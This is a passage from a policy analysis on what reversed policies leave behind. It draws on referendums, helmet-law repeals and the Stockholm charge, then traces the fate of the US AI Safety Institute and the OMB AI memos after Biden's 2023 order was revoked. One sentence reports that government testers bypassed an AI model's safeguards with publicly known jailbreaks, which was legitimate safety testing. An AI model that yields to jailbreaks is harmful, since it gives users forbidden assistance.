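Opposition is the best-documented drawback. The fund Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who heads a tech industry group, told the magazine that the fund was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation and wouldn't necessarily have happened without it. This fits Teles and Schmitt's warning that early successes can mobilize the other side and make later change harder.

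But a claim of harm needs a counterfactual too. The fund's existence doesn't show that the 2023 order provoked it, since the fund appeared seven months after Trump revoked the order, and Kovacevich blamed Anthropic's push for new laws. As Mass Driver argued on LessWrong, a serious AI bill would probably have met resistance whenever someone introduced it.

The same caution applies to the wider backlash. Techdirt's *2024* (2024) argued that advocates took their alarm about AI too far in 2023 and that it backfired the following year. Governments certainly lost interest in AI safety. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, and by early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about safety. But Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists several other possible reasons,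 including changes of government and a stronger sense of international competition. Any of these could have reduced interest even if nobody had resented the earlier policies.

Leicht's praise for the institutes also complicates the case against the 2023 order. The US institute was set up after the order, and Leicht thought this link had exposed it to political attack. The order deserves some credit for the success Leicht describes if it led to the institute's creation. If the government would have founded one anyway, the order added only the political risk. Britain founded its institute without a comparable order. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht credits that to repeated meetings between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and prominent safety advocates, which suggests that a sympathetic leader could have been enough.

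## What remained after repeals outside AI

The argument over the 2023 order has so far rested mostly on reasoning and anecdote. Researchers in other fields have better data because American states and towns adopt and repeal many similar policies. Some have tracked whether policies remained in force. Others have measured how people behaved after a rule was repealed, which is closer to measuring what a reversed policy leaves behind.

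### How long a narrow win lasts

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. The policies that passed were usually more popular than those that failed, so they were more likely to be in force decades later whatever the result of the vote. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore have been misleading.

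Freitas-Groff avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design. He used only votes that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, typically 50 percent. If a measure wins 50.4 percent of the vote, bad weather or a different contest on the same ballot could easily have defeated it. On average, the measures that barely passed should therefore resemble those that barely failed in everything except the result. What happened after the narrow defeats is roughly what would have happened if the narrow winners had failed.

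According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS page about the research, narrowly winning a vote raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. Many of the losers became law in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but then the gap stopped closing.

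The pattern hardly varied with a policy's topic, political leaning or budget. It wasn't confined to trivial laws that nobody would bother to repeal, and it grew stronger when Freitas-Groff left out policies that had arguably become obsolete. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern. Charities that pay for policy campaigns have typically assumed that a win adds roughly five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100 years, although that figure requires projecting beyond the data.

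His preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention. A measure reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that having a policy in place increases support for it over time.

This finding is encouraging for people trying to pass a policy, but much less so for those hoping a repealed one will return. If a law lasts because nobody revisits it, its repeal can last for the same reason. The finding also gives little support to the Overton window argument, which assumes that people accept a policy more once a government has adopted it.

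When a repealed policy returns, its earlier adoption may not have helped. In Freitas-Groff's study, nearly 40 percent of the policies that narrowly lost their original vote were in force a century later. To show that adoption left a lasting benefit, a researcher would have to find that repealed policies return more often, sooner or in a better form than similar policies that no government had adopted. Freitas-Groff's main comparison can't settle this, because it groups policies by whether they passed, not by whether they were later repealed.

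### What advocates do after losing

One reason losing policies so often become law is that their supporters try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, measured how often this happens with local votes on paying to preserve open land. They used records of 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. Like Freitas-Groff, they compared places on either side of the threshold for passing.

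Within five years, municipalities where a land preservation referendum had narrowly failed held 0.47 more such referendums than those where one had narrowly passed, and approved 0.28 more. About 0.3 of the 0.47 extra referendums came in the first year. The paper takes these figures to mean that nearly half of the losing places tried again and over a quarter succeeded. That reading is slightly loose because the figures are differences between two groups, and some of the gap could come from winners holding fewer votes because they already had what they wanted.

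As a rough estimate, a narrow win adds about 0.72 of an approved measure after five years. The winning town has one approved measure immediately, but the losing town approves 0.28 more than the winner over the next five years. Counting the win as a whole additional measure would overstate its effect by more than a third.

Winning later also brought in less money. On average, places that lost at first never caught up in land funding with those that won. When losing municipalities tried again, they asked for about 40 percent less money per resident than winners that held another vote, although the gap was smaller among places where the first vote had been close.

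Support tended to rise on the second attempt. Places that had lost by less than 10 points gained 10.7 points at the next vote. Gill and colleagues suggest that voters may warm to a proposal they have seen before, but also note that an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more normal one. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, or even whether the second vote concerned the same piece of land.

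Freitas-Groff's estimate of 40 percentage points already accounts for such repeat attempts, because many of the measures that narrowly failed had supporters who tried again. He also estimated an effect of about 60 points for a successful campaign on an issue that nobody would otherwise have pursued. This second estimate relies on the fairly strong assumption that passing a measure has the same effect at the first attempt as at later ones.

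A repeal leaves advocates in much the same position as a narrow defeat, since they still want the policy and still have an organization. If they win a similar policy a few years later, their persistence may explain the win better than the earlier policy does. Their persistence would count as a lasting effect of the earlier policy only if they kept going, or became better at campaigning, because that policy had once been in force.

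### Helmet laws and the habit that mostly disappeared

Motorcycle helmet laws provide unusually good evidence about behavior after a repeal, because researchers can count helmets from the roadside and states have changed the laws many times. No state had a helmet law before 1966, when Congress passed a law that led to highway funding penalties for states without one. By 1975, 47 states required every rider to wear a helmet. Congress dropped the penalty that year, and by 1978 half the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

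A later round of helmet law repeals began in 1997. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) compared roadside surveys and accident records from before and after the change. *Evaluation of the Repeal of Motorcycle Helmet Laws in Kentucky and Louisiana* (Ulmer and Preusser, 2003) did the same for the next two states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration commissioned both studies and summarized a third in *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal*.

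| State and year of repeal | Riders wearing helmets under the law | Riders wearing helmets afterward | Change in deaths per registered motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 1997 | 97% | 52% (1998) | Almost none |
| Texas, 1997 | 97% | 66% (1998) | +19% |
| Kentucky, 1998 | 96% | 65% (1999), 56% (2001) | +37.5% |
| Louisiana, 1999 | 100% | 52% (2000 and 2001) | +75% |
| Florida, 2000 | Nearly 100% | 53% (2002) | +21% |

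The helmet laws had raised helmet use by 40 points or more, but little of that increase seems to have lasted after the repeals. More than half of riders still wore helmets after each repeal, but many people wear them without any law. A 1991 GAO review, which Preusser and colleagues summarize, found that use generally ranged from 42 to 59 percent in places with no law or one that covered only some riders. Use soon fell into that range in Arkansas, Louisiana and Florida, and a little later in Kentucky.

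Texas offers the best test because it had already weakened and restored its helmet law once before weakening it again in 1997. The state required all riders to wear helmets from 1968 to 1977, then only minors until 1989, when it restored the rule for everyone. If more than nine years of compulsory helmets had created a lasting habit, it should have been visible in the 1980s, but observed use was below 50 percent just before the full law returned. In accident records from 1975 to 1998, 79 percent of the motorcycle operators killed in July had worn helmets when the full law was in force, compared with 19 percent when it was not.

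Slightly more of the law's effect may have survived the second Texas repeal. Observed helmet use fell from 97 percent to 77 percent within three months and to 66 percent by the following May, still higher than before 1989. Among injured operators, the rate then held steady at about 57 percent through 1998. A general rise in helmet use could explain this as well as habit could. By 2023, 72 percent of riders in states without a full helmet law wore helmets, according to IIHS's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025), an evidence summary from an insurers' research institute. An evaluator who compared Texas only with its own past could mistake that national trend for a lasting effect of the old law.

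Florida's surveys also show that much of the compliance with a law can be superficial. In 1998 almost every rider wore something on their head, but 35 percent wore helmets that did not meet the federal safety standard. After the repeal that group shrank to 6 percent, while the share in proper helmets fell from 65 to 47 percent. Many of the riders in substandard helmets had probably worn them only to avoid a fine. The drop in total helmet use therefore overstates the loss of real protection, and anyone estimating what a rule achieved needs to know how much of the compliance served its purpose.

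The partial repeals also weakened the helmet requirements that remained for young riders. Texas still required helmets for riders under 21, but use among injured operators in that group fell from about 85 percent to 64 percent. In Florida, the share of riders under 21 killed while not wearing helmets rose from 26 percent in the three years before the change to 45 percent in the three years after. IIHS says there is no practical way to enforce helmet laws that apply only to some riders. Young riders may also have copied the adults around them.

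More recent evidence from Nebraska supports the same conclusion. The state ended its helmet requirement for most adult riders in January 2024. Helmet use among crash patients at five trauma centers in eastern Nebraska fell from 84 to 20 percent. Crash patients are not typical riders, but such a large drop makes it unlikely that riders had a strong habit of wearing helmets.

The benefits of the laws generally ended when helmet use fell, but it is hard to say how many deaths each repeal caused. More people were riding motorcycles, and the national death rate per registered motorcycle rose by 18 percent between 1997 and 2001. Ulmer and Preusser attribute part of the increase in deaths in Kentucky and Louisiana to extra riding. For Florida, NHTSA estimated that growth in registrations alone would have led to 242 deaths a year. There were 301 in 2002, so the repeal and any other changes could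 account for up to 59. Michigan's 2012 repeal had no measurable effect on deaths, but head injuries increased, and a study described in Michigan Medicine's *Motorcycle helmet repeal linked to 26% rise in crash-related hospital costs* (2026) also linked the repeal to higher medical spending.

### Whether the helmet laws came back

Most states that repealed their motorcycle helmet laws did not restore them. By 1983, 28 states had repealed laws requiring all riders to wear helmets. Only six of them had restored the requirement by the end of 1992, and three of those six later repealed it again. As of April 2026, 17 states and the District of Columbia required every rider to wear a helmet, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*. This supports the idea that repeals tend to last, but it may exaggerate the effect because many states had adopted the original laws under federal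 pressure and might never have chosen them freely.

In 1991 Congress tried to revive full helmet laws with a mixture of grants and penalties, and it could cite a favorable review by the GAO. Only Maryland adopted a full helmet law in the rest of the 1990s, and Congress repealed the penalty in 1995. Two decades of adoption and repeal had produced much stronger evidence for the laws, but this evidence did not make them easier to pass.

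Most states that repealed universal motorcycle helmet laws kept a requirement for young riders. No state had any helmet law before 1966, so the universal laws may have helped make this limited rule acceptable. But many legislatures might have adopted the limited rule anyway. Utah had never required adults to wear helmets, and by 1992 it also had a rule for young riders.

Restoring a law may not undo the damage from repealing it. Louisiana brought back its helmet law in 2004, but the death rate did not return to its earlier level, according to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries by state*. The repeal may have attracted riders who kept riding after the law returned. But motorcycle deaths were rising across the country until 2007 and 2008, so they might have risen in Louisiana even if it had never repealed the law.

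### Habits, norms and institutions that lasted

Three cases from outside the United States left more behind, though the effects were not always good.

Stockholm's congestion charge produced a small lasting change in habits. From January to July 2006 the city charged drivers to cross a boundary around its center, and traffic across that boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge then stopped for a year. In *The Stockholm congestion charges – 5 years on*, Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues (2012) reported that most of the traffic returned immediately, but volumes stayed 5 to 10 percent lower than before the trial. Some drivers had apparently found other ways to travel and kept using them. The extra bus services the city added for the trial ran until the end of 2006, so they may explain part of the effect.

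Opinion changed more than traffic did. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but in September 2006 a majority in the city voted to keep it. A new national government brought it back in August 2007, although its parties had opposed the trial. This was easier because the cameras and payment system already existed. Living with the charge seems to have made it more acceptable, contrary to the general pattern in Freitas-Groff's data. But drivers could see the shorter queues for themselves, and the trial had ended on a planned date, not because opponents defeated it.

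In an experiment at day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, a temporary rule damaged a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten centers over 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centers began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late, and lateness rose to about twice its earlier level. The centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed at the higher level. There was no similar increase at the four centers that never had a fine.

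Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents originally felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but that the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy, and they still saw it that way after the fine ended. Alternatively, parents may have been unsure how the centers would react to lateness, and the small fine taught them that nothing worse would happen. The experiment followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, so the old norm might have recovered later. Still, it shows that removing a rule does not always restore the earlier behavior, and that the remaining effect can be harmful.

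Australia's carbon price left an institution in place after its repeal. The government charged large emitters for their greenhouse gases from July 2012, and a newly elected government repealed the policy in July 2014. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo (2014), in *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions*, estimated that the price had cut emissions from power generation by 11 to 17 million tonnes in two years. They thought it had probably had little effect on investment in power plants, because companies doubted that the policy would last. Emissions from the main electricity grid began to rise again after the repeal.

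The Clean Energy Regulator, which Australia created in 2012 to run its carbon price and related programs, survived the carbon price's repeal. It now administers a newer scheme that limits emissions from large industrial sites, so the government did not have to build a new agency to run it. But the regulator had also taken over emissions reporting and renewable energy certificates, both of which were older than the carbon price. That other work gave a hostile government a reason to keep the regulator, which would have been easier to close if it had only run the repealed policy.

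### How far this evidence applies to AI companies

A small group of companies makes the most advanced AI models, and these companies deal with the government repeatedly. One that suddenly stops cooperating may face the same officials when it seeks a contract or when Congress considers new rules, whereas a motorcyclist who stops wearing a helmet risks little beyond their own injury. The company will also have already paid for the staff and systems needed to test its models and report the results. For both reasons, companies may keep up a practice after a repeal when individual riders would not, though some may do so only because they expect a new law in California or Europe.

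Companies can also anticipate a repeal. Australian power companies held back long-term investment because they thought an election might end the carbon price. AI developers had similar reason to doubt that the 2023 order would stay in force, because Trump promised during the campaign to rescind it. A company that expects a rule to disappear can meet its requirements as cheaply as possible, much as some Florida riders did by wearing substandard helmets, and that kind of compliance is unlikely to last.

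The Haifa result also suggests that a weak rule could leave companies less careful after it ends than they were before it began. Before a government regulates an industry, companies may be cautious because they don't know how officials would respond to carelessness. They may lose that caution if they learn under the rule that a worrying test report brings no penalty. The comparison shows only that such an effect is possible, because the Haifa parents paid a fine to do what they wanted, whereas a reporting duty does not charge companies for taking risks.

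Helmets mainly protect the people who wear them, and the law gave riders years to get used to them, yet close to half of riders in several states stopped wearing them within a year or two of repeal. Much of the benefit of an AI company's safety reports goes to other people, so unless customers, investors or officials keep asking for the reports, a company has less reason to keep producing them than a rider has to keep wearing a helmet.

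Freitas-Groff's results also need adjusting for AI. He found that policies were less likely to last when they could be expected to attract more public interest after the vote. AI attracts a great deal, so both the adoption and the repeal of an AI policy are less likely to be permanent. He also found that policies Congress had rejected often passed later in a weaker form, probably because legislation is easier to negotiate than a yes-or-no referendum. Executive orders are negotiable in the same way. The return of a milder AI policy a year or two after a revocation would therefore be unremarkable, and crediting the original policy would require evidence beyond the resemblance.

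Finding what remains of the 2023 order will require following particular people, documents and company practices from before January 2025 to the present. Researchers studying helmets and referendums could compare hundreds of votes, or count riders in one state and check the trend in others. But the United States has one federal government and only a few companies at the frontier of AI, and most of what those companies reported under the order is secret.

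## Staff and institutions after the 2023 order was revoked

Australia's carbon price left behind an agency that a later government could use. The closest parallel in US AI policy is AISI, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI still tests models for the Trump administration, but it has a small budget and no permanent head, and senior officials have made major decisions about AI models with little input from it.

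### Whether the order created the institute

Commerce announced AISI separately on 1 November 2023, after Biden had signed the 2023 order, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). An August 2024 press release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses AISI, says only that the institute's founding followed the order (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). News reports often credit the order with creating AISI, including Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* and Goldman (2026), *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

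Because AISI was founded separately from the order, it survived when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. But no statute established the institute, and Brookings described its position in March 2025 as temporary. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, could probably have closed it whatever Trump's review of work under the order concluded. AISI still existed a year after the revocation because Lutnick decided to keep it.

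The separate founding also makes it harder to credit the order with what the institute has done since. Officials must have planned the two together, since the announcements came two days apart, and the order gave NIST some of its early work. Five days before the revocation, NIST published a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term. But NIST said that AISI's evaluations would also build on voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the Biden administration in July 2023, three months before the order. The administration already wanted outside testing by then, and might well have founded an institute, as Britain did, even if Biden had never signed the order. It is safer to credit AISI to Biden's AI policy as a whole, and only partly to the order.

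### Testing under two presidents

AISI's most important early step was to sign memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. AISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The order's reporting duty covered tests that companies ran themselves, while the agreements let government staff test the models directly. The companies had also signed the agreements voluntarily, so the agreements did not rest on the Defense Production Act and could continue after the duty ended.

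Brookings describes two evaluations that AISI published before Trump took office. In November 2024, AISI reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested on biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards. The new version was more capable than the old one in every area, but testers got past its safeguards using publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to answer forbidden questions. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's o1 was stronger than comparable models in some areas and weaker in others. AISI had tested o1 before its release, but published the results 13 days after OpenAI made the full version public.

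When the institute was renamed in June 2025, Lutnick attacked its past work, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although AISI's work with companies had been voluntary. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that the center would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its new duties also included opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Under Biden, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described a broader mission that included watermarking AI-generated content so that people could recognize it.

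The testing itself changed less than Lutnick's words implied. Both 2024 evaluations had already covered biology and cybersecurity, and the center kept the voluntary agreements. It later published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, according to Axios.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. Commerce said it had renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The center also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This shows that the testing program was active, but not that any company delayed or changed a model because of it.

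These events are the best evidence so far that reversed AI policies can leave lasting value through personnel. The new agreements came a day after reports that the White House, largely because of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, was considering more oversight of AI models. The center could hardly have negotiated with three companies in a day, so it must have started before the reports appeared. When senior officials decided they wanted models tested, they already had an office whose staff knew how to do it.

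AISI's history gives a rough idea of how much time this saved. The institute took about ten months from its founding to sign its first agreements and just over a year to publish its first pre-release evaluation. At the same pace, a new office founded in May 2026 would not have published one until around the middle of 2027. A new office would probably have been faster than that, because AI companies now have more experience with government testers and a worried White House could have pushed it to hurry. Still, the saving was probably several months, at a time when companies were releasing new models every few months.

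### How the center lost influence in 2026

The center's technical work continued through 2026, but its position in the government got worse. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Unnamed officials gave reporters a different reason, saying nobody had told them about the appointment. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced Burns at the end of the month.

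Later in May, Commerce took down the part of its website describing the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still evaluating frontier models and doing research. But outsiders could no longer see its results, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

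The center also had little say in the year's most important decisions about particular models. Commerce, its parent department, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The center also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

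This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on AI safety. Technical findings can influence a decision without anyone mentioning them in public. For instance, after the White House first reacted to Mythos, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the center still has a basic weakness, because no law requires anyone in the government or at an AI company to act on its findings.

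Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would lead the center as acting head. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the resignation left the center without a permanent leader. It still had none in November. By then it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

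In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the resulting article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), feared political appointees might alter or suppress findings the tech industry disliked. Others thought being closer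 to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

The center's experts might gain the influence over decisions that they lacked in the Mythos case, and what they learned under two presidents would stay in the government. But companies share unreleased models voluntarily, and they may share less if they think the testers answer to politicians. The center could also lose its most experienced people to the White House and have trouble rebuilding if a later president dismisses them.

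### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, roughly shows how a similar body can develop without a hostile change of government. Like CAISI, it has no power to regulate companies, but Transformer found it much more effective, and funding is part of the reason.

Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024 and up to $10 million again for 2026. The institute, now called CAISI, also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times as much and its staff at more than three times as many. ABC News, which leaves out the loan, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. Both ratios imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. Even the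 America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has said CAISI lacks appropriate funding.

The difference also appears in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. The cards list none found by CAISI, although both companies are American and the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing.

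British testers also have better access to people in power. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation in other parts of government. American testers had no comparable access to the people deciding what to do about Mythos.

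The reversal of Biden's policy explains only part of the gap. AISI was already small in 2024, under Biden, and Congress has given it about the same amount of money under Trump. The missing credits in system cards are also weak evidence about the quality of its work, since CAISI may have found problems that the companies fixed without publishing them, or that the administration wanted to keep private. The reversal explains more about the center's standing than its budget. Britain's institute has not had a director removed within days or been ordered to stop publishing, and the British government has kept the institute's technical staff close to decision-makers.

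### Where the people went

Paul Christiano is the clearest example of expertise that outlasted the change of president. He led work on aligning models at OpenAI before joining AISI under Biden, and was still the center's head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. Transformer writes that many people consider the center's small staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A new testing office would have had to recruit such people from companies that can pay them far more.

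Kelly left soon after Trump's inauguration and joined Anthropic to lead its work on "beneficial deployments". Anthropic may have benefited from her experience of running a government testing body, and a future administration could try to hire her back, but she was not available to the Trump administration when it became interested in testing. The center has lost other staff, according to ABC News.

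These departures matter more in a small office than in a large agency. If only a few people know how to test a model for biological risks, losing one or two of them can set the work back by months. Frequent changes in leadership also make recruitment harder, since a researcher considering leaving a company for the office can't know who will be in charge or whether anyone will be allowed to read the results.

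The order's wider hiring drive probably had less lasting effect. Many of the 250 or more AI practitioners it brought in had little job protection because they were so new. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring on his first day back in office. In February 2025 agencies began dismissing thousands of employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts one or two years for new hires. That month Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which had brought people with advanced degrees into government since 1977. In March the administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built digital services for other agencies.

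These cuts were part of a general effort to shrink the federal workforce and were not aimed at the 2023 order. They would have threatened recent AI hires even if Trump had left the order in place. Trained staff are therefore a fragile legacy, because an unrelated decision about budgets or hiring can remove them. Showing that the hiring drive had lasting value would require knowing how many of the 250 still work in government, and how many of those would have joined without it.

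### Whether moves to Anthropic did harm

People who leave government can also create resentment. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have contributed to its bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. If so, Biden's AI policy had a harmful lasting effect, because it produced experts whom Anthropic wanted to hire, and their move there made the company look like an extension of the previous administration. Burns, who lost the job at CAISI after coming from a company the White House distrusted, would then be one of the people harmed.

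This explanation is plausible, but others fit the facts at least as well. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, the administration responded by labeling the company a national security threat, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. That dispute could have caused serious hostility regardless of who worked at the company. Anthropic was also pushing for AI legislation that much of the industry opposed.

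The timing is another reason for doubt. By early May 2026 Trump was telling CNBC that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that the two sides would get along. The company had hired Kelly long before that, so the president's improved mood had nothing to do with undoing such hires. Relations seem to have improved and worsened with particular deals and disputes. Resentment of former Biden officials may have made those disputes worse, but it can't have been the main cause of each change.

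Only part of any such harm would be due to the 2023 order. Anthropic could have recruited officials from Biden's White House without it, and creating Kelly's institute was a separate decision. The larger harm may come from how the White House now chooses staff. Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked at one of the few companies that build them. If the White House rejects candidates because it dislikes their former employer, it will have fewer qualified people to choose from and will exclude some whom earlier government work helped to train.

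### Bills to make the center permanent

A statute would give the center the legal basis it has lacked since 2023. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and several colleagues tried to establish and fund AISI through an appropriations bill in 2024, and in February 2025 he promised to try again. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved his AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The same day, the committee voted 29–0 in favor of writing into law the National AI Research Resource, the order's computing program for researchers.

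The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032. Authorization only sets a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Transformer reports that House rules also keep such a bill from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million.

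Obernolte has also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would make the center more like a regulator.

| | The center in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision by the Commerce Department | Statute | Statute |
| Money per year | About $15 million, including a loan | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million |
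| Place in government | Inside NIST | Inside NIST, with a study of whether to move it | In Commerce but outside NIST |
| Role toward AI companies | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Much the same | Also licenses and oversees the auditors that frontier developers would have to use |

Under the broader draft, developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Democrats' opposition to that provision nearly ended its chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass pieces of it separately. In July 2026, House members introduced a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

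The unanimous committee vote is some evidence against the argument that Biden's order turned Republicans against AI safety. Republicans on the committee were willing to make the institute, a Biden-era testing body, permanent even though the White House was treating it badly at the time. This suggests that any damage to the institute's reputation among Republicans in Congress was limited. The vote doesn't show that the order helped, because Obernolte had backed the institute while Biden was still in office.

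Putting the center into law would make it much harder for one administration to close. Transformer expects greater stability would also help the center attract talented staff. A law would not necessarily solve the problems of 2026, because the center already existed and had money when the White House removed Burns and when the administration stopped the center's reports. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to protect the director from sudden removal or require the center to publish its work. Congress would also have to require other officials to consider the center's findings to give it more influence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks a frightening event could suddenly produce the political interest needed for a stronger center.

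After the committee vote, the AI Security and Innovation Act still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Until a version passes, the center's future will depend on the president and the commerce secretary.

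## Reuse of definitions, thresholds and rule texts

The text of a reversed policy, unlike a testing office, can survive without staff or a budget. Researchers can compare it with later policies to check whether drafters used it as a template.

Shared wording is the strongest evidence of reuse. When two documents contain the same long sentences and no older source contains them, the later drafters almost certainly worked from the earlier text or a copy of it. A shared structure, such as the same duties for the same kinds of officials, is weaker evidence, because people who face the same problem often arrive at the same arrangement. Two policies with similar aims may be unrelated. Word-for-word copying shows only where a text came from, and the reversed policy made a difference only if the drafters would otherwise have written something different or taken longer.

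### Two memos on how agencies use AI

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued its first memo under the 2023 order, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). The memo required federal agencies to adopt safeguards for risky uses of AI, appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI uses.

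Trump's version, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), came out on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in his replacement order. The memo, M-25-21, formally rescinds M-24-10. In a fact sheet that the IAPP quoted, the White House claimed that its new AI memos "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration".

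But much of the text is the same. Both memos apply only to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", not to whole information systems. Both let a chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the rest of that long sentence also matches. In a footnote about training a model on its own test data, OMB changed only one word, from "harm" to "degrade".

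The deletions also indicate that OMB's staff wrote M-25-21 by editing M-24-10. M-24-10 defines the risks of using AI as "risks related to efficacy, safety, equity, fairness, transparency" and three other qualities. M-25-21 has the same definition without "equity". Its suggestions for consulting the public still begin with usability testing and include customer surveys, but they no longer mention federal labor unions.

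M-25-21 may also retain a trace of M-24-10's section numbering. It refers agencies to "the definition provided in Section 6" when they decide whether a use is high-impact, but that definition is in Section 5. M-24-10 had its definitions in Section 6. A late reordering of the new memo could also have caused this error, so the matching sentences are much better evidence of reuse.

The table compares the two memos with an order on agency use of AI that Trump signed in December 2020.

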